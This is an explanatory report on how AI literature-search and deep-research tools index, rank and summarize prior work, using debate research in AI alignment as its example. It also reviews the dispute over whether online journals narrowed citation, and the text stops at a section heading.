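# How AI literature search and summarization shape researchers' picture of prior work, in AI alignment and elsewhere

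## How search tools and AI systems build a picture of prior work

Researchers usually start a project by looking for prior work, to learn what others have tried on the same question, what came of it, and what nobody has looked at yet. They used to do this with library catalogues, search engines, colleagues and the reference lists of papers they already had. Many now ask an AI system, which runs the searches and writes up the results. Their view of a field therefore depends partly on which papers exist and partly on how the tool finds, selects and summarizes them. This matters in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, because the field is young and much of its work appears outside journals.

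In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human who could not have answered it alone judges which side is right. Suppose a doctoral student thinks of letting each debater cross-examine the other about its earlier statements. She asks an AI tool whether anyone has tried this. The tool returns two pages with about 25 references and a remark near the end that cross-examination in debate is largely unexplored. She drops her other plan and spends the next five months working on cross-examination.

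The remark may fairly describe the papers the tool used. But Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano had already written about cross-examination and their trials with human debaters in a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers.

A search tool produces an answer like hers in five steps. First, the tool's maker decides what goes into the index, the collection of documents that the tool can return. The tool then ranks the documents that match the question and chooses papers to use from the top of the ranking. A language model summarizes those papers. Finally, the summary describes the status of the idea, in this case as neglected. The post could have dropped out at any of the first four steps, and the two pages would have looked the same to her in each case.

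### Citations, language models and retrieval

A citation is a reference in one work to another. Authors cite to give credit, to rely on a result without proving it again, to name a method or dataset they used, to show where their own work fits, or to dispute a paper they think is wrong. A citation that disputes the cited work, or contrasts the citing work with it, is called a contrasting citation. It adds one to an ordinary citation count, just as a favorable citation does. Universities and funders still use these counts to measure impact. Atmakuri, Singh and Downey (2025), in *Making AI citations count with Asta*, point out that the citations AI systems make in their answers have not been counted so far. Their employer, the research institute Ai2, now publishes a dataset of the papers its tool cites.

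A small share of papers receives a disproportionate share of citations, a pattern researchers call citation concentration. One cause is the Matthew effect, in which well-cited papers gain more citations because they are already well cited. The sociologist Robert Merton named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew and used the term for the extra credit that famous scientists receive. It is hard to prove that earlier citations cause later ones, since a paper may also gather citations by being good. Search tools can add to the effect when they show well-cited papers first. So can recommender systems, which suggest papers without being asked, based on what a user or similar users have read.

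A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions. When asked for references, it can cite from memory, which means naming papers it learned about in training instead of searching for them. It then has no access to anything newer than its training text, and it may produce a plausible title for a paper that doesn't exist. The alternative is retrieval, in which software fetches documents from an index and adds them to the model's input along with the question.

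Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) explain in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* that the software matches passages to a question by turning the question and every indexed passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are similar in meaning. A passage can therefore match without sharing a word with the question. A tool that retrieves passages can still draw on the language model's memory. The one they studied labels statements that no retrieved passage supports as "LLM memory", and they found some of these in one round of tests and almost none in another.

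A "deep research" tool plans, searches, reads, searches again based on what it has read, and writes a report with citations. *What Is Deep Research?*, a help page from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, compares using such a tool to sending a colleague to the library for an afternoon rather than asking them a quick question at their desk. In this report, "AI review" means any summary of prior work written by a language model, whatever the method.

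### The tools in late 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all build deep research into their general assistants. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that users can edit the research plan before the search begins, and that the tool searches the public web and any uploaded files by default. Users can also restrict the search to chosen websites or give those sites more weight. This is useful for alignment questions because users can add the Alignment Forum by hand.

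Google Scholar, the free academic search engine, instead returns annotated lists of papers. Its Scholar Labs feature, which Google (2025) launched that November, splits a question into topics and relationships, searches for all of them and explains how each paper it returns bears on the question. Google gives few other details, but the librarian Aaron Tay guesses from testing that the feature runs about ten variants of the question and then screens the results one by one. In August 2026 Google Scholar (2026) added Quick Read, which briefly presents a single paper, focusing on what the user asked, and includes a section of caveats.

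Other developers build tools only for researchers. Ai2's tool, Asta, finds papers and writes cited reports, and Ai2's *Asta* page says it will help "clarify what's established or still unresolved in a field". According to Elicit's *AI for Scientific Research*, Elicit searches over 138 million papers and attaches a citation to each generated sentence that makes a claim. An older Ai2 page, *Elicit*, says that Elicit searches Semantic Scholar, Ai2's own database of papers, which Asta also uses. Elicit may have changed its source since then, but if it has not, comparing the two tools' results is only a partly independent check.

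FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, built a tool for the student's question, called HasAnyone. Sam Rodriques recalls in MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that the founders built it after asking themselves what questions scientists ask all the time. In *FutureHouse Platform*, Skarlinski, Nadolski and colleagues (2025) relaunched it as Owl, for the question "Has anyone done X before?", and suggested using it to find research gaps "in minutes rather than weeks". It is now called Precedent. According to Edison Scientific's *Agents* page, it draws on 150 million published works and other research, patents, US clinical trials and a database of drug targets. The list has no separate entry for forum posts or laboratories' websites.

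In Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude*, Skarlinski explains that Owl emphasizes recall, the share of the relevant papers that a search finds. Recall is the right measure here because a claim that nobody has done something is only as reliable as the recall of the search behind it, while a single paper is enough to prove that someone has. However, makers' pages are advertising and give little information about recall in any particular field.

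### From the index to the summary

The best recent test of AI tools on a whole literature review, from start to finish, comes from meteorology. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. An earlier team, with one member in common, had collected the 102 articles that contain the phrase and recorded how each one used it, so Al Kalbani and colleagues could count what the tools missed. The test covers one topic with one run per tool, and the exact figures would surely differ for alignment.

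Search results depended first on what each tool indexed. A search for the phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, a subscription database that searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which searches full texts. Without a controlled library login, the five AI tools each found between 7 and 42 of the 102 articles, and together they found 57. Al Kalbani and colleagues also ran two of the tools with and without a university library's subscriptions. With the subscriptions, one tool went from 42 articles to 82 and the other from 15 to 79.

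Some of that gain was unrelated to payment. One publisher makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked automated requests from one of the two tools, which found none of the 11 articles there before login. Most alignment work is free to read, so paywalls should matter less, but blocked requests and missing full text could still matter.

Ranking and choosing are easiest to follow in Asta, because Ai2 has published how it works. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa describe the sequence:

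1. Asta rewrites the question as two queries. One looks for keywords in about 108 million abstracts, and the other looks for similar meaning in passages from some 12 million open-access full texts.
2. Up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts come back. Asta scores them by a weighted sum of two numbers, the closeness of the embeddings and BM25, a standard formula that rewards a text for containing the words of the query, rare words above all. A second model then reorders them.
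3. Asta keeps the 50 most relevant passages, extracts quotations from them, sorts the quotations by theme and writes a section on each theme.

A search returns candidate papers, which the tool can choose from when it writes. Citations influence which papers become candidates. Semantic Scholar's developers say it favors direct title matches and highly cited papers with recent dates. The libraries at Singapore Management University say Google Scholar naturally brings seminal papers and reviews to the top. This is useful to a newcomer to a broad topic, but less useful to the student, who needs one obscure post.

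The choice among candidates is also unstable. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions about research evaluation twice, four days apart. The ten reports had similar totals, 262 references the first time and 273 the second, but the overlap varied by question. For one question, 21 of the first report's 22 references reappeared; for another, 13 of 38 did. In half of the first-round reports, Asta cited more papers than it had marked as relevant during the search, perhaps partly because it also cites papers mentioned in the quotations it extracts. A reader cannot tell from the report why Asta included one paper and not another.

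Summarizing went better in some respects. When Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles, two expert reviewers judged the syntheses largely accurate. The tools did worse on weight and emphasis. Only 18 of the articles discuss the Spanish plume substantially. The tools identified all 18, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. When asked where the literature agrees, all three gave answers that were more confident than the literature supports. One synthesis described "absolute consensus", although the instructions prohibited calling anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

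The last step, assigning a status, often takes only half a sentence, with a phrase such as "widely studied", "largely unexplored" or "since discredited". The phrase frequently has no citation, because no single paper could support it. In Asta's case, a judgment about a whole literature would rest on fifty passages. Such a search can support only a narrower claim for the student, that none of the passages reports a test of cross-examination.

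### Where alignment research appears

Much alignment research first appears as a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review. Debate, for example, was first proposed in a preprint. Many preprints later become conference papers, because large conferences do most of the reviewing in machine learning that journals do in other sciences. The same work can therefore exist in two or three versions, and a database that fails to merge them splits the citations between them.

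AI companies also publish research reports and accounts of how they tested a model before release on their own websites. These can be long and technically detailed, but outside reviewers have often not seen them, and the company can revise the page later. Other alignment work appears as posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and similar sites, and little appears in journals. The posts range from half-formed ideas to full experiments, and much of the field's criticism appears in the comments on them.

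Preprints do well in at least one tool. In Asta's own citation records, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa found that the preprint server arXiv supplies more citations than any journal, over twice as many as the runner-up. Forum posts are in a weaker position regardless of how well each index covers them, because forum writers mostly cite by hyperlink and citation databases generally count reference lists.

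A proposal and the objections to it can thus end up in different places. In December 2020 Barnes described on the Alignment Forum what she called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long that neither side can point to the flaw in it. This is among the best-known difficulties with debate, but a tool that covers the 2018 preprint that proposed debate and not the forum will miss the post. Later papers on debate discuss the problem, so a wide enough search would find it second-hand.

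### Established, neglected, refuted, contested

An idea's status is the standing a review gives it. All four labels apply to specific claims that can be established or refuted, such as "debate helps a weak judge answer questions about a text he has not read", and not to a general topic such as "debate".

A claim is established when evidence from more than one independent group supports it and serious attempts to find a fault have failed, under conditions that researchers can specify. It is refuted when a test or an argument shows that it is false as originally stated. One failed experiment on one model seldom does that, and a weaker version of the claim often survives. A claim is contested when results conflict, or when researchers draw different conclusions from the same results.

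Unlike the other labels, "neglected" describes effort. It means that few people have worked on an idea compared with how much work it deserves. How much work an idea deserves is a value judgment, so two reviewers can agree on every paper and still disagree about neglect. A neglected idea can also have another label. If two small experiments on a promising idea give opposite results and nobody has run a third, the idea is both contested and neglected. An idea can also be neglected because nobody has tested it, in which case it can't be called refuted.

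A citation count doesn't show whether later authors agreed with a paper or worked on its idea. If a paper has 400 citations, later authors may have confirmed its claim and built on it, they may be split over it, or they may cite it as the standard example of a mistake. They may also mention the idea in their introductions while hardly anyone works on it, so that it is well known but neglected. The Spanish plume comes close to this last pattern, since four of the 102 articles that contain the term are specifically about it.

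Low citation counts are just as ambiguous. The paper may be only three months old, or the same idea may have a larger literature under another name. The work may be in forum posts that link to each other. Several groups may also have tried the idea without success and never written it up, so no index records their work.

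## How to tell whether a search tool narrows reading: the dispute over online journals

A search tool can narrow reading by sending many researchers to the same few papers. AI tools are too new for there to be a long record of their effect on reading, but one exists for the earlier move to online journals. From the mid-1990s, academic journals went online, and researchers who used to leaf through printed issues began searching by keyword. In 2008 a sociologist reported that this had narrowed what they cited. Others soon replied, using largely the same citation records, that citations were spreading over more papers.

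Much of the disagreement arose because the two sides measured different things, and studies of AI tools can easily go wrong in the same way. Both sides also used citations as an imperfect stand-in for reading, since researchers read a great deal that they never cite.

### The case for narrowing

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, combined two databases for *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (*Science*, 2008). One contained the articles and reference lists of about 6,000 highly cited journals. The other listed when each journal appeared online, how many years of back issues it offered there and whether readers had to pay. This gave him 26 million articles with known online availability and another 8 million that cited them.

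Evans used fixed-effect regressions because the journals that went online early may already have been more popular, which would make a simple comparison of online and printed journals misleading. A regression estimates how much one quantity changes, on average, when another does, while holding certain others constant. A fixed effect for each journal removes the influence of everything about the journal that stays the same over the years, such as its field, so the regression compares each journal with itself before and after more of its issues went online. He did the same for subfields, such as ornithology.

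He also controlled for the year and for the length of the citing articles and their reference lists. When he studied the age of cited work, he also controlled for the age of the words in article titles, because researchers who have moved to a new subject will cite newer papers however they search. He measured availability in the year before each citing article appeared, when its authors were presumably writing it. His main analysis covered citations to articles from the previous 20 years.

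The most striking result was a drop in the number of different articles researchers cited. For an average journal, the model predicted that five more years of issues online, both free and through paid services, would cut that number from 600 to 200 a year. For an average subfield, it predicted a fall from 25,000 articles to 15,000, and from 19 journals to 16. Cited work also became more recent, with each extra year of issues online lowering its average age of 5.6 years by about a month.

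Citations were also spread less evenly among the cited articles. Evans measured this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure market concentration. Here, it is the sum of the squares of each article's share of the journal's citations. The index is 1 if a single article gets every citation, and close to 0 if many articles each get a small share. Ten more years of paid online access raised the predicted index from 0.088 to 0.105. One divided by the index gives the equivalent number of equally cited articles, which fell from about eleven to nine or ten. A journal with 600 equally cited articles would score below 0.002, so the average of 0.088 is probably due in large part to small journals with hardly any citations. Free access slightly lowered the index within journals, but within subfields it was associated with more concentration on the central journals.

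### Why online search might have this effect

Evans thought that searching and following links had replaced browsing. Someone looking for an article in a printed volume had little to go on except titles and authors, and passed a lot of unrelated articles on the way, some of which turned out to be useful. An online search skips those articles, and the links in a paper lead straight to the papers it cites. Researchers thus learn quickly which earlier papers their colleagues consider important and cite them too, which speeds up the Matthew effect, the tendency of well-known papers to attract more citations. Evans worried that ideas that didn't catch on quickly would soon be forgotten.

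His data contained no record of how anyone searched, so this was an interpretation, and others soon proposed different ones. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, suggested that researchers had become choosier. When they could read only what their library could afford, they cited what they had, sometimes after reading only the abstract. Once they could read everything, they could cite only the best of it. He pointed to astrophysics, where nearly all papers were already free to read and reference lists had become slightly shorter. He accepted that researchers also followed the crowd, but he thought selectivity was the better explanation. *Science* later printed a letter headed *Narrower Focus May Be More Efficient* (2009).

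The regressions can't show which of these two explanations is right, because both predict that researchers will cite fewer articles. To find out, somebody would have to look at the articles that researchers stopped citing and judge whether they deserved a citation.

*Online researchers have access to more articles but cite fewer* (Open Access News, 2008) collected other early replies. Bill Hooker blamed prices. Subscriptions were getting more expensive, libraries were cutting back to essential journals, and the concentration within journals rose only with paid access. Prices may explain part of the result, but they can't explain all of it, because Evans also found that each additional year of free issues went with 14% fewer distinct articles cited.

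Carol Tenopir, who had studied researchers' reading habits since 1977, had found that their reading had broadened over the previous ten years. They were reading more older articles, and articles from more journals. She suspected that citations would catch up with reading after a few years. Alternatively, people may read more widely but cite less of what they read, in which case citation counts would be a misleading measure of whether reading had narrowed.

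### The reply: citations are spreading out

The best-known challenge came from Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008). *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* tracked the citations that 27 million papers received in the two and five years after publication. For each year's papers, it measured what percentage accounted for 80% of the citations. A higher percentage means that citations are more spread out.

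In natural science and engineering, 28% of the papers from 2005 received 80% of the citations, compared with 23% in 1990. The figure rose from 24% to 33% in medicine and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend. The share of papers with at least one citation had also been growing since the 1970s, and the Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated citations are, had fallen for most of the century.

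The history is less smooth than the paper's title suggests. In natural science and medicine, citations became more concentrated from the 1960s until about 1990, then began to spread out again. Hardly any journals were online in 1990, so online search did not cause the earlier rise in concentration.

Larivière and colleagues concluded that the narrowing was either marginal or an artefact. They acknowledged that they had no variable for online availability, but this limitation matters more than they allowed. They measured a trend by comparing two dates, whereas Evans estimated an effect by comparing what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened at the same date if journals had remained print-only.

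The trend in how many articles researchers cite and the effect of online access on that number can have opposite signs. Suppose researchers cite 600 different articles from a journal in 1995. The field then doubles in size, and by 2005 they cite 800 with online access, but would have cited 1,000 without it. The number has grown by 200, yet it is 200 lower than it would have been without online access. Someone who looks only at the trend will wrongly conclude that online access did no harm, while someone who looks only at the effect may wrongly conclude that researchers now cite fewer articles than they used to.

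The numbers in that example are invented, but Evans described the same situation. Researchers cited more distinct articles every year from 1965 to 2005, and he claimed they would have cited even more if journals had not gone online. The drop from 600 to 200 is therefore a prediction from a model rather than a decline he observed in any journal.

So the trend doesn't refute the effect, but it makes a very large effect hard to believe. By 2008 most journals were online. If five years of online issues cut the number of cited articles to a third, something else must have raised it about threefold to hide the drop. Such a large offsetting rise is unlikely in medicine, where 80% of the papers from 2005 were cited within two years, because the share can't go above 100%. The comparison is rough, since Evans counted the articles cited in a single year from 20 years of issues, but a much smaller effect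 fits both sets of figures more easily.

### Testing the causal claim

The most convincing way to estimate an effect is to assign the change at random. Nobody did this with whole journals, but Davis and colleagues did it with single articles. According to *Studies on access* (2009), a review of this literature, their trial made 247 of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals free to read. The free articles got more downloads but no more citations in their first year. Because they were chosen at random, the extra downloads could not be due to the free articles being better. However, the trial compared free access with paid access, and it did not measure whether citations became more concentrated.

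Evans had to compare each journal with itself over time. This controls for anything stable about a journal, but not for other things that changed while it was going online, such as the age of its articles. An article's citations usually rise for some years after publication, peak and then decline. If a volume goes online as its citations approach their peak, the rise will look like an effect of online access in a regression that ignores age.

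McCabe and Snyder (2015), in *Does Online Availability Increase Citations?*, tested how much the estimated effect of online access depends on the controls used. They collected by hand the dates on which 100 economics and business journals put each volume online, then added controls one at a time. When they controlled only for general time trends, online access seemed to raise a volume's citations by nearly 300% (the median of ten estimates). When they added a fixed effect for each volume, which removes lasting differences in quality, the median fell to 5%. When they also allowed each journal's volumes to have their own pattern of aging, it fell to 1%, and none of the ten estimates differed reliably from zero.

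McCabe and Snyder then rebuilt a model that Evans and Jacob Reimer had published in 2009. Their version gave a rise of 33% for recent articles, close to the 26% that Evans and Reimer had reported for economics and business. When they put the controls for age and time back in, the rise disappeared. They also explained that without these controls, online access falsely appears to help new articles and hurt old ones. This bias could be mistaken for researchers turning to more recent work, which is part of what the 2008 study reported.

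McCabe and Snyder objected to the 2008 study in particular on several grounds. It used fixed effects for journals instead of individual volumes, so it could not account for changes in a journal's quality over time. It fitted one time trend to all journals. It did not use robust standard errors, which allow for uneven or correlated errors, so its results may look more certain than they are. Its directory of online journals had no entries for 1995 to 1998 and got some dates wrong. The directory also left out JSTOR, a large archive of back issues that many researchers used, so a journal available online only through JSTOR would have counted as not online.

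The drop from 600 to 200 has a further weakness. Evans explained that the fixed effects in the model behind it apply to how widely a journal's counts vary, not to their average level. Lasting differences between journals may therefore still influence the estimate. His results on the age of citations and on the Herfindahl index came from ordinary regressions, which don't have this problem.

When McCabe and Snyder looked at JSTOR separately, they found that doubling the number of subscribing institutions raised citations by about 10%. Popular and obscure articles both gained. More articles received at least one citation, especially among the oldest, though not among those published after 1995. This is close to the opposite of narrowing. The publisher Elsevier's archive of back issues had no measurable effect, so a result for one platform, or one AI tool, may not hold for another.

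The economists' study is limited to 100 leading journals in two neighboring fields, and it does not repeat the regressions on the Herfindahl index. The press release for the 2008 study, which Open Access News quoted, described the narrowing as strongest in the life sciences and less noticeable in business. So the effect should be weak in business journals even if it is real elsewhere. But the flaws in the controls would affect every field. The 2008 study therefore doesn't establish that online access narrowed citation, and the figure of 600 to 200 is not a reliable guide to the size of any effect. A small effect in some fields remains possible.

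### How the measure decides the answer

Even researchers who only want to know whether citations are becoming more or less concentrated have disagreed. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that they disagree mainly because these researchers treat uncited papers differently.

Their measure was the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one paper out of many has them all. For *n* papers with an average of *m* citations each, the two indexes are:

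- Herfindahl = the sum of *s*², where *s* is a paper's share of all citations
- Gini = the sum of |*x* − *y*| over all pairs of papers, divided by 2*n*²*m*, where *x* and *y* are the citation counts of the two papers and each pair counts twice, once in each order

A small example shows how they can disagree. In year A, ten papers come out. Five get no citations and five get 4 each. In year B, another ten come out. One gets no citations, four get 1 each and five get 4 each.

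| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Total citations | 20 | 24 |
| Gini, all ten papers | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Gini, without uncited papers | 0 | 0.28 |
| Herfindahl | 0.20 | 0.146 |

In year A, each of the five cited papers has a fifth of the citations, so the Herfindahl index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. In year B, the five leading papers have 4/24 of the citations each and the four minor ones have 1/24 each, so the index is 0.146. To get the Gini index for year B, we add up the differences in citations over all ordered pairs of papers, which gives 168, and divide by 2 × 10² × 2.4 to get 0.35. Without the uncited paper, there are nine papers with an average of 2.67 citations, the differences add up to 120, and the Gini index is 0.28.

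The leading papers did equally well in both years, but four papers that would have had no citations got one each. Most people would call this broader use of the literature, and the Gini index for all ten papers falls, which indicates less inequality. If the index covers only cited papers, it rises, because the four added papers are at the bottom of that group and make it less equal.

Kozlowski and colleagues found the same thing on a large scale, using journals that the database Web of Science had covered continuously from 1980 to 2020. They counted citations forward, by following those that all the papers published in a year later received, and backward, by tracing all the references in a year's papers to earlier work. When they included uncited papers, the Gini index fell by 5% to 8% over the period in both counts. When they excluded them, the forward count showed a fall of up to 2.5% or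 hardly any change in nearly all cases, while the backward count showed a rise of 4% to 7%.

Uncited papers could make this much difference because they had become much rarer. Across the whole database, 34% of papers from 1980 had no citations after ten years, excluding self-citations, compared with 11% of papers from 2010. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of this decline to the growing number of papers from Europe and Asia, which cite many papers that would otherwise have gone uncited.

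Citation concentration fell mainly from 1990 until sometime between 2005 and 2010. Before and after, it was flat or rising, depending on the method. Over the whole period, the top 1% of papers kept about 10% of all citations, while the share of the top 10% fell from 50% to 44% (counting citations in the two years after publication), so the decline came from papers just below the top 1%.

The treatment of uncited papers, which Kozlowski and colleagues suggest as the reason earlier studies disagreed, explains only part of the disagreement. The Herfindahl index automatically leaves out uncited papers, since a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. Yet Larivière and colleagues also calculated it from reference lists, and it fell, probably because the index depends on the number of papers. If *n* papers share citations equally, it is 1/*n*, so it goes down as a literature grows. In the example,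 too, it falls while the Gini index for the same nine papers rises.

Uncited papers also cannot explain the drop from 600 to 200. That count already reflects them, because when researchers cite fewer of a journal's articles, more go uncited. The question is still whether online access caused the drop.

### Older articles, lesser-known journals and authors

"Narrow" can also mean that researchers cite only recent papers, only famous journals or only famous people. In a January 2009 letter to *Science*, which Open Access News excerpted, the Montreal group reported that references had been getting older since the mid-1960s. The median age of references in science and engineering was 4.5 years in 1955 and more than 7 years in 2004.

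In nuclear physics and astrophysics, which had been online longest, references by contrast became more recent for part of the 1990s and then older again from 2000 to 2007. The letter writers concluded that the 2008 study had measured a temporary effect. This would make sense if journals put recent issues online first and older ones later. A study of AI tools could also mistake a temporary effect for a lasting one if it covers only their first few years.

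Two papers from the Google Scholar team in 2014 also found broader citation. Verstak and colleagues reported that the impact of older articles was growing, and Acharya and colleagues reported the same for non-elite journals. Kozlowski and colleagues cite both papers as signs that digital search helps researchers find more varied work. The findings fit that view, but they are again trends, and they come from people who build a search engine.

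Nielsen and Andersen found in 2021, however, that the most cited authors were receiving a growing share of all citations, even after allowing for the growth in papers and the longer reference lists. This can happen while citations spread over more papers. If a well-known researcher goes from three papers a year to ten, often with more co-authors, her share of citations can grow even if each paper is cited no more than her papers were before.

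### What to specify when measuring an AI tool

Anyone who claims that an AI tool narrows or broadens reading should state what they are comparing it with. If alignment researchers cite more papers in 2026 than in 2023, the tools may have helped or hindered that trend. The best way to estimate a tool's effect is to randomly assign which questions researchers answer with it and which they answer without it. Studies that only observe who uses AI, including later work by Evans, must account for possible differences between users and non-users in subject, seniority or the age of the papers they need.

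The choice of which papers to count matters as much. If a study counts only the papers a tool cited, it leaves out the ones the tool missed, just as a backward count leaves out uncited papers. Counting every paper the tool searches is no better. Asta cites a few dozen of millions in any one report, so the Gini index would be close to 1 however well the tool worked. The measurement needs a list of relevant papers compiled without the tool. For a question about alignment, the list should include forum posts. It should also treat a preprint and its conference version as one paper.

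It also matters whether a study looks at single answers or at all of them together. Suppose a hundred students ask a tool about debate and each gets 25 references. Together they see only 25 papers if every list is the same, but 2,500 if no lists overlap. Each list has the same length either way, so a study of single answers would find no difference.

A study should also specify whether it counts the papers a tool found, the papers the tool cited or the papers the researcher then read, and over what period. The safest way to report concentration is to give both the number of distinct papers and the Gini index, with and without uncited papers. Comparisons between tools should adjust for the length of their reference lists, because a longer list will usually contain more distinct papers even if the search was no better.

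These figures don't measure whether the missing papers were worth reading. A tool that drops twenty weak papers on debate narrows the literature in a way Harnad would welcome, while one that drops only the post on cross-examination that the student needed changes the count by one.

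## Finding papers: what a tool indexes and what it ranks first

To use the post on cross-examination that the student needed, the tool had to have it in its index and rank it high enough. If the post was not in the index, no wording of her question would have found it.

### What the indexes contain

Google Scholar builds its index with programs that visit websites and copy what they find. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* limit the index to sites that consist primarily of scholarly articles. Journal and conference papers, preprints, theses and technical reports count, but news articles, book reviews and editorials don't. Each article needs its own web address, a title, an author and a date, and readers must be able to see the whole abstract without signing in.

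LessWrong and the Alignment Forum publish research alongside questions, announcements and book reviews, so as whole sites they probably fail the first test. AI companies' research pages have a better chance because technical reports qualify, but a page that mixes reports with product news may still fail. Google Scholar also doesn't accept files over 5 megabytes, and a long report with many charts can exceed that limit.

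Whether Google Scholar indexes a document depends heavily on its format. An author who saves a forum post as a PDF, adds a list of references and uploads it to a personal homepage can expect to see it in Google Scholar within several weeks. The list matters because the software looks for formal references under a heading such as "References".

Google Scholar also lists some works it has never collected, because other papers cite them. A forum post that several preprints formally cite may therefore appear as a title with no text. The student would find it only if her search words were in the title.

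Semantic Scholar, the database behind Asta, offers about nine times as many abstracts as full texts, so for most papers Asta can search only the abstract. If a paper on debate tests cross-examination in an appendix and doesn't mention it in the abstract, Asta can find the test only if it has the full text. Alignment papers should be available in full more often than average because so many are free preprints, and Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa note that Asta favors fields with more papers on arXiv.

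OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research maintained by the nonprofit OurResearch, takes many of its records from repositories such as arXiv and from Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for publications. A forum post normally has neither a repository record nor such an identifier, so a tool built on OpenAlex alone would miss most alignment work published as forum posts.

General assistants such as ChatGPT search the open web instead, where forum posts and labs' reports are as easy to reach as any other page. But news stories, company blogs and other people's summaries of the same work can rank above them.

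Google recommends checking whether Google Scholar covers a website by searching for the titles of several dozen of the site's papers. The same check works for any tool, so a reader who knows ten important forum posts on a topic can search for each by title. If none turns up, the absence of forum posts from the tool's results is weak evidence that forums have no relevant work.

### How much alignment work the indexes leave out

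Published maps of the field give different figures for the share of alignment research that lies outside journals, conferences and preprint servers. The figure depends largely on which sources each map searched.

Some studies of the field leave out even preprints. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures how much safety and ethics researchers work together, using 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. It excludes arXiv, partly because preprints have not passed peer review and may not represent who takes part in a field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) is also limited to peer-reviewed work, and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including work on arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Someone who relied on either study would see many university researchers but few of the arguments that alignment researchers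 have online.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of work on structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, shows how much difference preprints make. Of its 112 studies, 35 are arXiv preprints (31%), 40 are journal articles and 31 are conference papers. The reviewers used a further, targeted search to add seven influential works that their first search had missed. Several used older terms, and some were outside the chosen databases. Those seven are 6% of the final total, but the true share of missed work could be much higher, since the targeted search could have missed works too.

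Following citations from one paper to the next avoids the problem of search terms, but the results depend on the starting papers. A LessWrong user built the database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* by starting with about 350 papers, collecting some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and having Claude, Anthropic's language model, pick out and summarize those clearly about AI safety. The database now has nearly 4,000 papers. Its maker warns that it underrepresents blog posts and anything else without an arXiv version, and that it overrepresents the topics of the first 350.

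Readers soon found gaps in the database. One, who used to work on Anthropic's interpretability team, pointed to Transformer Circuits, the website where the team publishes its research, and to Distill, an online machine learning journal. The database had the arXiv versions of most Transformer Circuits papers but lacked two papers, and it had nothing from Distill. The reader had overlooked the arXiv versions because they had almost no citations, presumably since people cite the web pages instead. A tool that indexes only the arXiv version of such a paper may treat a well-known result as obscure. It will also miss results that appear only on the web pages.

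StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, another attempt to map the field, deliberately includes selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, as well as individual researchers' blogs and YouTube channels. One of its developers wrote on LessWrong that it did not yet collect comments, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know whether an idea has been refuted.

The broadest of these maps is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual list of research agendas with about 800 links. According to its *Methodology* page, Arb Research collected all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged "AI", arXiv papers that matched any of three search phrases, and all papers by about 120 researchers. It used a language model to filter and sort the 3,300 candidate links. The model systematically left things out, so the team went through the filtered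 links again by hand. They warn that a paper's or researcher's absence from the review is not strong evidence about its relevance.

Language models can also add things that don't exist. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader complained that the entry on his group had correct links but made-up titles, and that it listed a critique with a placeholder web address.

The review also shows why the missing share matters more than its size suggests. Among Google DeepMind's outputs, it lists a 2025 progress update on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The team found them disappointing on practical tasks and decided to work on them less. It posted the update on the Alignment Forum, while many of the papers proposing and improving the method are on arXiv. As with debate, a tool that indexes only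 papers would miss one of the best-informed reports against the method, though other groups published similar doubts as preprints.

### Where Asta's references come from

A tool with a large index may use only a small part of it. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta two rounds of questions. The 262 references in the first round came from 105 sources (journals, conferences and preprint servers), and the 273 in the second came from 111.

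Asta cited most sources only once, but *Scientometrics*, *PLoS ONE* and arXiv together supplied 29% of the references in the first round and 31% in the second. The top ten sources supplied about half in both rounds. These figures are approximate because some references named no source and some journals appeared under two names.

A careful librarian would also produce much of this apparent concentration. *Scientometrics* is a leading journal on research evaluation, so it should come first for these questions. *PLoS ONE* and arXiv each publish so many papers that a tool picking relevant papers at random would cite both often. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa consider the share of general sources excessive. They may be right, but they had no independent list of relevant papers for comparison.

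The papers varied widely in citation count. In the first round, 56 of the 262 references had more than 100 citations and 28 had none. Asta's overall citation records cover about 113,000 questions and roughly 4 million citations to 2.1 million publications, or about two citations per publication. Over half of those publications date from 2020 or later. These figures don't suggest that the tool returns only famous papers. However, some spread was inevitable because users asked about fields ranging from medicine to computer science, and the average could hide a narrow set of papers within any one topic.

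### How much the first place is worth

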